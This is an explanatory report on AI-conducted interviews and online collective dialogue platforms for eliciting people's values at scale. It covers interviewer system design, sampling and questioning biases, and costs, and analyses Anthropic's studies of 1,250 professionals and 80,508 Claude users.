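# AI-conducted interviews and online dialogue platforms for eliciting values at scale

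## What these tools are and what they are compared with

In an AI-conducted interview, a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) asks a person questions, reads the answers and chooses what to ask next. On an online dialogue platform, a large group of people answer open questions and rate one another's answers. Companies, nonprofits and academics now use both to learn what people value and, often, what they want from AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, released in March 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in one week of December 2025. Such projects are appealing because they seem to avoid a choice that has troubled social researchers for most of a century.

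### Surveys, interviews and attempts to have both

A standardized survey asks everyone the same questions with the same answer options, so it is cheap to run with thousands of people and its results are easy to compare across groups and years. An interviewer can let people answer in their own words and ask them why, but interviewing takes a skilled person's time, so samples stay small. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who wrote about it in 1944.

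People can give the same survey answer for different reasons. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, imagine three people who tick the same anti-immigration answer. One has recently struggled to find an apartment and thinks mainly about housing. Another speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues and reconciles this with his vote for restriction by drawing his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third has hardly thought about the issue and, when questioned, turns out to be repeating her family's views. The shared score may be all a researcher needs to forecast a vote, but it is not much help in guessing which of the three might change their mind. The survey's designer also has to think of every answer in advance, and Wuttke and colleagues add that the listed options can give respondents ideas they didn't already have.

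Most of the interviews covered here are semi-structured. The interviewer works from an interview guide, a written plan of topics, main questions and permitted follow-ups. Everyone gets the main questions, but the follow-ups depend on their answers. A follow-up that asks for detail, reasons, an example or a clarification is called a probe. In a sample chat from Guven and colleagues, a person mentions being about 20 when they first thought about the green transition, and the interviewer asks what happened at that age to start it, which no fixed questionnaire could do.

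A few human-led projects reached survey-like numbers long before language models. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the USC Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive, a collection of testimonies about genocide, at roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies in 40 languages. It gives more than 60,000 people in 60 countries for Voices of the Poor, a World Bank project on the experience of poverty. Anthropic looked for precedents, found nothing larger than its own 80,508 interviews, and believes they make up the largest qualitative study ever. That is plausible by headcount, but The Next Web rightly warns that the older projects had far greater depth and stakes, and a headcount doesn't distinguish a testimony about genocide from a short chat about AI. The American Voices Project, a large interview study in the United States, relied on research assistants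 without expert experience, who trained quickly on a single guide.

Software took over the interviewer's role in stages, starting with survey chatbots that put a questionnaire's open questions into a chat window and could add a follow-up. *AInterviewer* (2026), a paper on a platform of the same name, includes one of these chatbots, from Xiao and colleagues in 2020, in its short history of AI interview systems. Wuttke and colleagues distinguish a language model that conducts the whole conversation from a program that adds probes to an otherwise fixed questionnaire, which they consider an improved survey. By that stricter standard, the history starts in 2023, when Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland reported on interviews conducted by the language model GPT-4. Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel followed with an open-source platform in 2024. Anthropic (2025) announced its own tool in December 2025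 after a trial with 1,250 professionals, and *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is a later Anthropic study in the same series, covering about 2,000 Claude users.

### Three jobs for the machine

Anthropic Interviewer is an AI interviewer, meaning a tool that uses an AI model to interview people. According to Anthropic, researchers set the goals of a study, Claude drafts an interview guide, the researchers correct it, and Claude then interviews each participant in that person's own language. In the trial with professionals, a conversation lasted about 10 to 15 minutes. Each participant talks only to the model and never sees what anyone else has written.

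The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are collective dialogues, in which software shows participants one another's answers. Participants are recruited through Prolific, a company that maintains a pool of paid participants for online studies, and they spend 15 to 60 minutes on the platform Remesh. A moderator sends everyone the same open question. Each person writes an answer, then judges a sample of other people's answers by saying whether they agree with one or which of two they prefer. The format was in use before it was applied to questions about AI. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that the United Nations has run more than 60 such dialogues since 2020, some of them alongside ceasefire negotiations in Libya.

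Participants in a collective dialogue don't get individual follow-up questions, but they do react to each other's answers, so a researcher can see whether an eloquent answer speaks for many people or only one. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) points out that in a large group, most participants cannot vote on most answers. Remesh fills the gaps with models that predict each person's agreement with every answer, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes. The percentages it reports can therefore be based partly on predicted votes.

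*Talk to the City*, an open-source program from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, only analyzes text that people have already produced, using a language model to group similar arguments into clusters. The institute intends it for leaders of unions, government agencies and similar bodies who do not yet know which topics matter most to their members and do not want to impose a frame by asking narrow questions. The institute rules out using it for secure voting, which is sensible because a map of arguments is a poor way to count supporters. It also advertises the tool as offering both depth and scale, with links from every summary to participants' own statements, which help readers check the summaries. However, the program cannot ask participants what they meant, so any depth has to be in the text already.

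One project can use a machine for more than one of these jobs. Anthropic had Claude conduct the interviews and then sort the 80,508 transcripts into categories, so Claude's tendencies could affect the results at both stages.

### Why AI developers want this material

A company that runs a chatbot already has a record of what people type into it. In 2025, Anthropic complained that this record covers only what happens in the chat window. It includes a teacher's request for a lesson plan, but not what she did with the plan, how she felt about using it or what part she wants AI to play in her work later. Anthropic acknowledges that it has a commercial motive, to improve its products, as well as a scientific one, and says that the findings help shape how it builds Claude.

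The Collective Intelligence Project worries that, by default, a small group decides when to release a model and what principles it should follow, although these decisions affect a great many people. It proposes regular public input with a "committed audience", meaning an organization that promises beforehand to take the results into account. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute were committed audiences for an earlier series of "alignment assemblies" in 2023 and 2024. Developers have their own reasons to welcome public input. In Anthropic's research on American opinion, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is built and used, so a company gains from being able to show that it consulted the public. That interest is relevant when the same company runs the interviews and analyzes them.

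Developers also collect human judgments, in far larger amounts, by showing people two answers from a model to the same request and asking which is better. These preferences are used directly to train the model toward the kind of answer people favor, but they come without reasons. Someone who picks the shorter answer may dislike padding, or may object to one sentence in the longer one. A stated value, such as "it should tell me when it isn't sure", supplies the reason and applies well beyond the two answers being compared. But if both answers admit some doubt, the value alone does not settle which of them admits enough. People may also make choices that conflict with the values they state.

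Some researchers therefore collect both. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Its research team first ran an exploratory study on Remesh, with about 200 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States), to find out which values people had in mind when they judged a chatbot's answers. The study covered four dimensions from existing research on values, including individualism versus collectivism and traditional versus secular-rational values. Interviews and collective dialogues mostly produce stated values, and somebody still has to decide what a model should do about them.

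### Depth, candor and bias

Depth is the extent to which an interview yields concrete, detailed accounts and the reasons behind them. "AI saves me time" is a thin answer. A Colombian office worker gave a deeper one, telling Anthropic Interviewer that AI had made it possible to cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Guven and colleagues measure specificity, the degree to which an answer describes a particular experience, by having two people score answers from 1 to 5. They also measure exposure, meaning the time spent with a participant and the amount of text this produces. Text is easy to count, but a brief phrase can convey as much as a long, wordy answer, and Guven and colleagues concede that length is a contestable stand-in for depth.

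Candor is how far people say what they really think or do, even when it is embarrassing or unwelcome to the listener. The usual obstacle is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to whoever is listening. Candor differs from depth, since a detailed story can be a flattering one and a short answer like "I don't check its work" may be perfectly honest. Candor is also harder to measure than depth, because researchers rarely know the truth well enough to check an answer against it.

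Bias here means anything that pushes results in one direction, unlike random error, which scatters them. It can come from how people are chosen, how they are questioned or how their answers are interpreted.

Anthropic recruited its 1,250 professionals through crowdworker platforms and warns that these workers may be more positive about AI, or more used to it, than the general workforce. The 80,508 later participants all had Claude accounts. Skilled interviewing cannot correct a biased sample. Going from 1,000 interviews to 80,000 cuts random error to about a ninth but does not reduce the bias.

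The general worry about the questioning is an interviewer effect, a change in answers caused by who or what is asking. Researchers have long studied this in human interviewers, and Guven and colleagues expect language models to have patterns of their own, which are hard to detect without access to the training data. A related problem is demand characteristics, cues in a study from which participants can guess what answers the researcher expects. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its trial, because participants knew that an AI was interviewing them about their use of AI. The order of questions can also matter, and The Next Web notes that the larger study asked about positive visions first.

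Reading the answers means coding them, or assigning passages to categories so that someone can compare or count them. Coding choices that seem clerical have large effects. In the study of 80,508 users, Claude assigned each person one main hope but any number of worries, so the count left out a person's second hope but included all their worries. Other researchers could reasonably have done the reverse. Replacing a human interviewer with a model directly changes the questioning, and also the reading if a model does the coding. It changes the sample only to the extent that different people agree to take part.

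### Which human is the benchmark

"Human-led" interviewing can mean an expert who sits with someone face to face, changes course to follow themes as they emerge and builds enough trust to hear things the person did not plan to say. It can also mean a research assistant with basic training and a script, of the kind that large projects employ. A model could match the assistant but fall well short of the expert. Wuttke and colleagues report roughly that pattern from earlier studies, in which AI interviewers performed about as well as students but collected less rich material than experts did.

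The interview setting affects the comparison as much as the choice of interviewer. Guven and colleagues compared their model with two trained but non-expert interviewers, who typed their questions into a chat window in half-hour slots. The model used the same guide and chat interface, which kept the comparison controlled. But typing removed tone of voice and physical presence, and the guide left out the usual opening that puts a respondent at ease. They think these conditions probably held back the humans more than the model, and suspect that a human's advantage in rapport could be substantial face to face.

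Very large studies should also be compared with questionnaires. Hardly anyone could pay experts to hold 80,508 conversations in 70 languages in a week, so the realistic alternative was a questionnaire, perhaps with a few comment boxes. An AI interviewer may well do better than comment boxes and still be much worse than a good human interviewer. Wuttke and colleagues accordingly offer their method as an addition to surveys and human interviews, and Guven and colleagues still recommend expert interviewers wherever a project can afford them.

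## How an AI interviewer is built and runs an interview

An AI interviewer consists of a chat window, a language model and an ordinary program that carries text between them. The model doesn't retain the conversation between questions, so each time the participant answers, the program sends it the researcher's instructions and a record of the conversation so far. The model then returns text that usually becomes the next question. Researchers can shape an interview by changing the instructions or by changing what the program does before and after it calls the model.

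### What the researcher writes in advance

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) includes the full prompt for its AI interviewer, which is the text the language model receives before it answers. The prompt first assigns the model the role of a professor who specializes in qualitative research. An outline follows, with the topic, a limit of about 30 questions and the exact wording of the first question. The prompt then lists six rules on style, which Geiecke and Jaravel drew from *Qualitative Literacy*, a book by the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco. The model should follow up on what participants raise and never suggest an answer. It should ask for concrete events, try to understand why people see things as they do, and make clear that any view is welcome. It should also ask one question at a time and keep to the topic. To study another topic, a researcher rewrites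 the outline and keeps the rules.

A guide can specify much more than this. For interviews with students about getting help with their studies, Guven and colleagues wrote six open questions about a time when the student received help and six about a time when the student needed help but didn't ask. Each question had a probe budget, a maximum number of follow-ups. "How did you get help?" allowed five, while a general question about reasons for seeking help allowed one. A student could be asked at most 44 questions, including follow-ups. Seven of the 20 AI-led interviews reached that maximum, so the length of those transcripts partly reflects the limits the researchers set beforehand.

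There is no obvious formula for how many questions each topic should get. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) gives each topic a priority and a number of questions, but in its case study on language models at work, one high-priority topic gets three questions and a medium-priority topic gets four.

### A single turn

To see what happens between one question and the next, suppose a study's main question is, "When, if ever, should an AI not do what a user asks?" A participant types that an AI should stop people from doing stupid things with their medicine and otherwise do as it's told.

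The system first checks whether the participant's message responds to the question. In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) use a "Security Agent" for this, a separate request to a language model that compares the message with the question before it. An answer about medicine would pass, and so would "I'd rather not say". A participant who told the system to forget the interview and write a poem would see a fixed message inviting them to rephrase or decline to answer. The program ends the interview after more than five such messages. Chopra and Haaland allow that many because people like to test the limits of the situation.

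Geiecke and Jaravel leave the same job to the model that conducts the interview, with instructions to bring the conversation back to the topic if it strays. If a participant writes something legally or ethically problematic, the model should reply with only a four-character code. When the program detects the code, it shows a prepared message instead and closes the chat. For interviews about meaning in life, they added a code for answers that might indicate depression, and the closing message then links to mental health resources. This keeps the model from improvising a reply to someone in distress, but it also ends the conversation just after that person has opened up. *AInterviewer* describes a platform that so far has no component for flagging such messages, and its developers consider it appropriate only for highly controlled settings.

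Once a message has passed, the system must either probe or move on. Chopra and Haaland's program decides by counting questions. Its interviews about why people don't own stocks had 18: an opening question with five probes, ten questions across three further topics, and two fixed closing questions. Counting ensures that every topic is covered, but it can cut off a participant in the middle of a long story or keep probing one who has nothing to add. The *AInterviewer* platform has a model judge after each probe whether the follow-ups so far are enough. In Geiecke and Jaravel's system, the interviewing model makes that judgment during the conversation.

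Suppose the interviewer has room for another question about the medicine. A good probe would be, "Can you describe a situation you have in mind?" The participant might write that her father once asked a chatbot how to halve his blood pressure tablets because they made him dizzy, and that it should have told him to call his doctor before it explained anything. She describes a warning here, although her first answer sounded like a demand for refusal. The interviewer could then ask what the chatbot should do if her father still wanted the instructions, since it would have to override him only at that point.

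A leading probe would be, "So would you agree that safety matters more than a user's freedom to choose?" She could easily say yes. The transcript would then contain a ranking of two abstract values, neither of which she had mentioned, and anyone coding the interview might record it as her view. A repetitive probe, right after the story about her father, would be, "Why should an AI stop people from misusing medicine?" She would probably repeat herself in fewer words.

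Chopra and Haaland instruct their model to ask neutral, open questions and to explore something new when the conversation becomes repetitive. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) adds a separate module that checks whether a new question repeats the meaning of an earlier one. This check could catch repetitive questions but would miss a leading question that hadn't been asked before.

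The interview ends when the interviewer reaches the end of the guide or the participant wants to stop. Chopra and Haaland use the last two questions to ask whether anything is missing and what the participant now considers the main reason, so people can revise what they said at the start. Geiecke and Jaravel have participants rate, from 1 to 4, how well the interview captured their views.

### One model or several

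In Geiecke and Jaravel's design, a single model receives the outline, the rules and the entire conversation at every turn. *SparkMe* (2026) classifies Anthropic Interviewer as the same type of system, in which one model works from a carefully written prompt.

Chopra and Haaland divide the work among four "agents", each a language model with its own instructions. In addition to the Security Agent, there is a Probing Agent that writes follow-up questions, a Topic Agent that introduces the next topic, and a History Agent that summarizes earlier topics for the Probing and Topic Agents. The *AInterviewer* platform also has a probing agent, and its classification agents answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant has already addressed the next main question. If so, a reformulation agent can reword that question to fit the conversation. The program determines which agent runs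 when.

The single model is faster. Geiecke and Jaravel's participants see the first words of the next question almost at once, whereas Chopra and Haaland's usually waited between two and nine seconds, with a median of about six. Chopra and Haaland also tried having three models each propose a different kind of probe and a fourth pick one. The questions improved, but they dropped the idea because the wait rose to 15 or 20 seconds. Those times date from 2023, and delays have since shortened. The three-agent system that Guven and colleagues ran on a small model took an average of 3 seconds per question, compared with 39 for the human interviewers. However, Chopra and Haaland suspect that instant replies feel unnatural and that a short pause gives people time to think.

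A better reason to divide the work is that it gives designers more control. Models do not follow written instructions as reliably as a program carries out a coded task, such as counting probes. Geiecke and Jaravel acknowledge that models at the time had trouble asking only one question per message, even though their prompt asks for it. Separate agents can also use different settings. Guven and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero for yes-or-no decisions and to 0.7 for writing probes, so that the decisions stayed consistent while the wording could vary.

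Adding parts also adds places where errors can occur. If the History Agent's summary omits the father's tablets, the Probing Agent cannot return to them in a later topic. If a classification agent wrongly marks a question as answered, the participant may never get to answer it. On the first day of their experiment, Guven and colleagues saw their AI interviewer repeat questions and, in one interview, produce long, irrelevant passages. They discarded all four AI-led interviews from that day and revised the system.

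The designs also differ in how much the model may invent. Geiecke and Jaravel can give their model a topic and an opening question and leave the rest to it, so they can set up a new study in minutes. Guven and colleagues let the model write only the probes, not the main questions. They want researchers to be able to defend every main question on theoretical and ethical grounds, which is hard if the model writes one mid-interview. Fixed main questions also make participants' answers easier to compare. If the model asks one participant about medicine and another about election advice, a difference in how much authority they would give an AI may come from the questions.

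Rewording raises a milder form of the same problem. A reformulation agent may add a bridge such as "Let's talk more about your use of AI at work", which leaves the question intact. It may also build the participant's earlier answers into the question, which makes it more specific and slightly different from the one others received. The *AInterviewer* platform therefore lets researchers require the exact wording. Fixed main questions seem clearly right for a study meant to count how many people hold a value, but they are less attractive for early exploration, when the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask.

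### Text and voice

Most of these interviewers work by text. Chopra and Haaland disable the send button until the next question appears, as do Guven and colleagues, so that people write a complete answer instead of several fragments.

A voice interviewer also needs speech recognition, to turn the participant's words into text for the language model, and speech synthesis, to read the model's reply aloud. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review written largely by staff of the company VKL Research, reports that the best English speech recognition gets about 5% of words wrong, or about 10.9% when transcribing in real time. At the real-time rate, the software would get about four words wrong in a 40-word spoken answer, which is roughly the length of the answers Chopra and Haaland's participants typed.

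In a closed survey, the software can check a doubtful word against the list of permitted answers, but open answers have no such list. Researchers can correct the transcript afterwards by transcribing the recording again, as Tirumala and colleagues suggest, but by then the model may already have asked a follow-up question based on a misheard word. Converting speech to text also discards the tone of voice, so the model receives only the words, as in a typed interview, and cannot detect that someone said "fine" bitterly.

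### Commercial and local models

Most AI interviewers have used commercial models that run on the provider's computers, so every answer goes to an outside company. Chopra and Haaland told participants that OpenAI would process their answers, would not train on them and would delete them after 30 days. Guven and colleagues consider this arrangement risky for confidential interviews. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, researchers who send such data to a company need a formal processing agreement and assurances that may be hard to get.

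They also object that providers update models without announcement. If that happens halfway through a study, later participants effectively have a different interviewer, and the researchers may mistake the effect for a difference between people. Geiecke and Jaravel reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of GPT-4o, from May 2024. However, another team may not be able to repeat the study once the provider stops offering that version.

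A model on the researchers' own computers avoids both problems, because the answers stay in-house and the model changes only when the researchers change it. However, this requires computing equipment and often means using a weaker model. Geiecke and Jaravel prefer the most capable commercial models because their single model has to follow a long prompt accurately. Guven and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a small, freely downloadable model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They would have preferred a model with fully documented training data, but the one they tried, OLMo 7B, did not interview well enough. The *AInterviewer* team has since begun testing gpt-oss-120b, a much larger downloadable model, and reports better probes and better handling of languages other than English.

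### What an interview costs

Times Higher Education's *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale* (2024) gives a cost of about £3 to £4 per participant for Geiecke and Jaravel's tool when researchers recruit through a service such as Prolific. A thousand interviews would then cost £3,000 to £4,000. Chopra and Haaland paid each participant about $12 for a session with a median length of 40 minutes, or some $4,700 for the 395 interviews they reported in 2023. (The study's registry entry, which Chopra and Haaland (2025) filed under the same title, counts 381.)

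They claim to have cut the cost and time of collecting interviews at least tenfold compared with human interviewers. Participant pay alone is $12 per interview, which implies that a comparable human-led interview would cost more than $120. That is plausible once a project pays for the interviewer, scheduling and transcription. Using an AI interviewer doesn't reduce the cost of participants' time or of reading the responses. Jaravel told Times Higher Education that researchers may end up with "millions" of sentences to sift through.

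### A field trial with software engineers

*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brazil, gives a candid account of how such a system can go wrong. The researchers built two customized versions of ChatGPT, one to ask about refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and one to ask about the use of AI in Scrum, a method of organizing a team's work. Participants opened a link, talked to the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes through their own ChatGPT accounts, asked it for a structured summary and pasted that summary into a form. The researchers received 66 submissions in three days without scheduling any appointments.

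Some failures were mundane, such as the chatbot taking one participant's cough for an answer. Other participants had to ask more than once before it switched languages. Five of the 66 submissions did not contain the expected summary, and one of those contained only the chatbot's offer to structure some content. Two more were about refactoring, although Scrum was the topic in the questionnaire. The form may have contributed to these problems, because it asked for a "transcript" when the chatbot produced a summary. The researchers had tested the system themselves but had not tried the full procedure on outsiders, a step they now recommend. The *AInterviewer* platform can rehearse an interview with simulated participants, which may reveal repeated questions but would not reveal problems caused by participants coughing or pasting the wrong text.

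The design also had weaknesses. Participants used whichever model their account offered, and nobody recorded which one. OpenAI may have kept the conversations or used them for training, depending on each person's settings, and the instructions did not explain this in detail. The team did not systematically collect the conversations, so it could not check what the summaries left out.

Sixty of the 66 participants rated the experience positively, but the probing was less popular. Nineteen found the questions too generic, 19 thought the chatbot was not sensitive enough to their answers, and 13 complained of repetition. Only 13 said that the follow-ups had helped them give more detail. All 66 had finished the interview, and the researchers do not know how many people gave up. They also did not measure whether the method saved them any time.

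Gheyi and colleagues conclude that AI interviews suit short, focused, low-risk studies, as a complement to other methods. They advise against relying on them alone for sensitive or emotionally demanding topics, or when people need to discuss code and diagrams in detail. Their advice about risk is sound, because most of these systems can do little for a participant in distress. There is less support for keeping interviews short, since the team didn't test long ones. Chopra and Haaland's typed interviews lasted a median of 27 minutes, and more than 95% of participants completed them.

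## What Anthropic's two interview studies did and found

Anthropic ran its interviews on its own website and kept full transcripts, which avoided the main problem with the Brazilian trial, where participants submitted only summaries. Its first study, with the 1,250 professionals, was mainly a practical test of the interviewer. The second asked Claude users around the world what they hoped for and feared from AI.

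### Planning, interviewing and analysis

Anthropic divides the work into planning, interviewing and analysis. For the first study, the researchers gave Claude a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before it drafted the interview plans. This prompt contained advice on good interview plans and the researchers' hypotheses about each group of participants. A second system prompt covered how to conduct the interviews. For the analysis, a researcher worked with the tool, which took the interview plan as input and returned answers to the research questions with illustrative quotations. A separate AI program grouped the transcripts into themes and counted how many participants mentioned each one.

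A model with a hypothesis may plan questions that make the hypothesis easy to confirm, and here the same plan also guided the analysis. Human interviewers usually know what a study hopes to find too, and one who knew nothing about it would probe badly. The research goal for scientists includes "trust levels, and barriers to adoption" among the things to examine, while the goal for creative professionals includes neither. Anthropic reports that trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews with scientists. Some of that 79% could come from the plan, though scientists may well worry more than artists about invented references. Anthropic released the transcripts, so anyone can look into this, for example by counting how often the interviewer brought up trust before the scientist did.

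### The professionals

Anthropic recruited 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals through crowdworker platforms. All had a main job other than crowdwork. Education, computing and the arts were the largest fields in the general sample. Nearly half the creatives were writers, and the scientists came from more than 50 disciplines.

Some of the results come from a short survey that accompanied the interviews. In the general sample, 86% said that AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. Other figures are counts of what came up in the interviews, in which 69% mentioned social stigma around using AI at work, 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future, and 48% said they had considered moving toward a job overseeing AI systems. These counts should be read differently from the survey results, because everyone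 answered the survey question about time, but a person who never mentioned stigma may not have thought of it.

The interviews with creative professionals best show what follow-up questions can add. All 125 wanted to stay in control of their work, and a questionnaire would probably have recorded only that. In the interviews, many also described times when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician admitted that a plugin had most of the control. Among the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI, although they mostly limited their use of it to tasks such as reviewing literature, coding and writing.

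Anthropic lists several limitations besides the crowdworker sample and the participants' knowledge that an AI was interviewing them. The interviews were text-only, so the interviewer could not pick up tone of voice. The study covered one point in time and mostly Western workers, and it cannot show that AI caused the productivity gains people described. Anthropic also acknowledges that other researchers might draw different conclusions from the same transcripts.

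Participants liked the interviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more, and 49.6% gave a 7. The conversation's success in capturing their thoughts was rated at least 5 by 96.96% of participants, and 99.12% would recommend the format.

These ratings are good evidence that people don't mind an AI interviewer, but they don't measure the depth of the interviews. Participants can tell whether the conversation was pleasant and whether the model misunderstood them, but not what a better interviewer would have asked. A model that accepts a thin answer, praises it and moves on could easily get a 7. Anthropic also had no comparison group that talked to a human or filled in a questionnaire, and when almost everyone gives a high rating, the ratings do little to distinguish rich interviews from poor ones. The software engineers in Brazil were nearly as positive, yet few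 of them said the follow-up questions drew out more detail.

### Do people describe their own AI use accurately?

Anthropic calls a use of AI "augmentation" if the person and the AI work on a task together and "automation" if the AI simply does it. Sixty-five percent of the professionals described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, and 35% described it as automation. In Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude, 47% were augmentation, 49% were automation, and the rest were unclassified.

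Anthropic offers five possible explanations for the gap between the professionals' answers and the Claude conversations, and three of them are compatible with accurate answers. The professionals may differ from typical Claude users, they may use different AI products for different tasks, and a conversation can look like automation when the person reworks the result after closing the chat. The other two are that self-reports depart from real behavior, as research on smartphone use has found, and that people see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. In its list of limitations, Anthropic leans toward these last two and mentions imperfect recall and social desirability as causes. Social desirability could apply here because "I work with it" sounds better than "it does my work".

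The two figures are also hard to compare because the interview figure counts people and the usage figure counts tasks. Suppose 65 of 100 professionals do 60% of their AI tasks collaboratively, the other 35 do 20%, and everyone has the same number of tasks. If all 100 described AI's main role correctly, 65% would report augmentation, but only 46% of the tasks would be collaborative. These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap of this size can arise even if everyone describes their own use accurately.

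The 47% usage figure also seems to depend heavily on how collaboration is defined. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations. A Stanford lab found that people set the direction while Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of its sample, and that they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. This result doesn't refute the 47%, because the lab asked a different question and studied later conversations.

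On this evidence, the gap is a weak reason to distrust the interviews. A better test would compare what people say with what the same people do. For interviews from March 23, 2026 onward, Anthropic's terms allow something close to this by letting it combine a participant's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use.

### The questions put to 80,508 users

For the second study, Anthropic used a pop-up on Claude.ai to invite users to an interview during one week in December 2025. Anthropic writes that it invited everyone with an account, but according to the launch FAQ, only people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks before could take part. The 80,508 people who took part lived in 159 countries.

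The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions. It first asked what the person had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would have AI help with in their life if they could wave a magic wand. It followed up by asking about the larger hope behind that wish. It then asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward this vision, and after that whether AI might develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Three participants have put their full conversations online, as *Interview with Claude* (2025), *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*, and all three follow this order.

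Claude then classified the transcripts, giving each person one main hope but any number of concerns, so the percentages for hopes add up to about 100%. The most common hope, at 18.8%, was "professional excellence", which means handing routine work to AI to concentrate on harder problems. Personal transformation (13.7%), life management (13.5%) and time freedom (11.1%) followed. Another 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve large social problems such as disease or poverty. When asked whether AI had already taken a step toward their vision, 81% said yes.

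People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and 11% raised none. Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Fewer people (6.7%) raised existential risk, which includes AI that humans can't control.

Figures like these depend heavily on the counting rules. Learning was the main hope of 8.4% of participants, but Claude found that 33% made some substantial mention of it as a benefit. The figure for unreliability rose from 27% to 37% when Claude searched whole interviews instead of classifying the answers about concerns. These differences would appear even if Claude applied every label correctly, and the later section on machine reading covers whether it did.

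Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) later analyzed the same interviews for occupation, career stage and productivity. The interviewer had not asked about these directly, so Claude inferred them from passing remarks. It found no clear indication about productivity in 42% of cases and could infer a career stage for only about half the participants. The average productivity rating was 5.1 out of 7, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". However, 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 through 7 were degrees of improvement, so even a score of 4, the midpoint, meant a gain.

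The main result was that people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their own job three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. This is plausible and agrees with Anthropic's data on where people use Claude most. Anthropic recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys, which seems right because someone who didn't mention job security may still have been worried about it.

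### Differences between regions

Overall, Claude rated 67% of participants as positive about AI, and the share was at least 60% in every country. Anthropic first described the figure as the share of "people" who view AI positively, then corrected the description a day later to the share of interviewees.

People in poorer regions were generally more hopeful. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Participants in Africa, South and Central Asia and Latin America more often wanted AI to help them start a business, and an entrepreneur in Uganda linked this to the difficulty of getting funding from outside the US or UK. North Americans more often wanted help managing their lives. Participants in East Asia were the least likely to be concerned about governance (12%) and surveillance (7%), but more likely than average to be concerned about cognitive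 atrophy, the weakening of people's own thinking through reliance on AI.

Anthropic suggests that workers in places where AI is less common have had less reason to fear it. The regions may also differ because Claude users in different countries are different kinds of people. An American user may be an ordinary office worker, while a Ugandan user may be far more unusual among Ugandans, in education or in enthusiasm for technology. Part of the regional difference would then be a difference between early and later adopters. The samples are also very uneven, with about 23,000 people in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, but only about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than 500 in Central Asia, by Anthropic's rounded counts.

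### Hopes and fears in the same person

Anthropic claims that people do not divide into hopeful and alarmed camps. It paired five benefits with five harms and had Claude record whether each person discussed them anywhere in the interview, and whether the person spoke from experience or expectation. Experience included things people had seen happen to others.

| Benefit | Mentioned (experienced) | Paired harm | Mentioned (experienced) |
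|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% (30%) | Cognitive atrophy | 17% (8%) |
| Better decisions | 22% (19%) | Unreliability | 37% (29%) |
| Emotional support | 16% (13%) | Emotional dependence | 12% (5%) |
| Saving time | 50% (37%) | Illusory productivity | 18% (17%) |
| Economic empowerment | 28% (19%) | Economic displacement | 18% (4%) |

In every pair, people who mentioned the benefit were more likely than others to mention the harm. The link was strongest for emotional support, where people mentioned both three times as often as chance would predict. The published shares give this ratio. Sixteen percent mentioned support, 12% mentioned dependence and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% must have mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have mentioned both.

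So the association is real but limited. Even in this pair, which had the strongest link, fewer than four in ten of the people who valued emotional support also brought up dependence. Anthropic is right that its participants don't fall into optimists and pessimists, but its description of tensions "within each person" fits only a minority of them, at least on any single topic.

### Asking about hopes first

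The script may have produced some of this overlap. Anthropic acknowledges that asking first for a positive vision and then for concerns that would counter it could make people dwell on both the tensions and the positive side, and that people may put less effort into later answers. It argues that the script can't explain all of the overlap, because the overlap should then be about the same for all five pairs, but it ranges from 1.6 to 3.0 times the level expected by chance.

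This argument rules out the script as the only cause, but the script's effect could still have been large. The question about concerns asks what would go against the person's own vision, and some visions bring their opposite to mind more easily than others. Someone who has just described talking to Claude at 3 a.m. can hardly avoid thinking about dependence, while someone who wants to start a shop may think of bad software before mass unemployment. The script's effect could therefore also be uneven across the pairs. Talkative people would also create some overlap by mentioning more of everything. One way to estimate this would be to compare the five pairs with mismatched ones, such as learning and emotional dependence.

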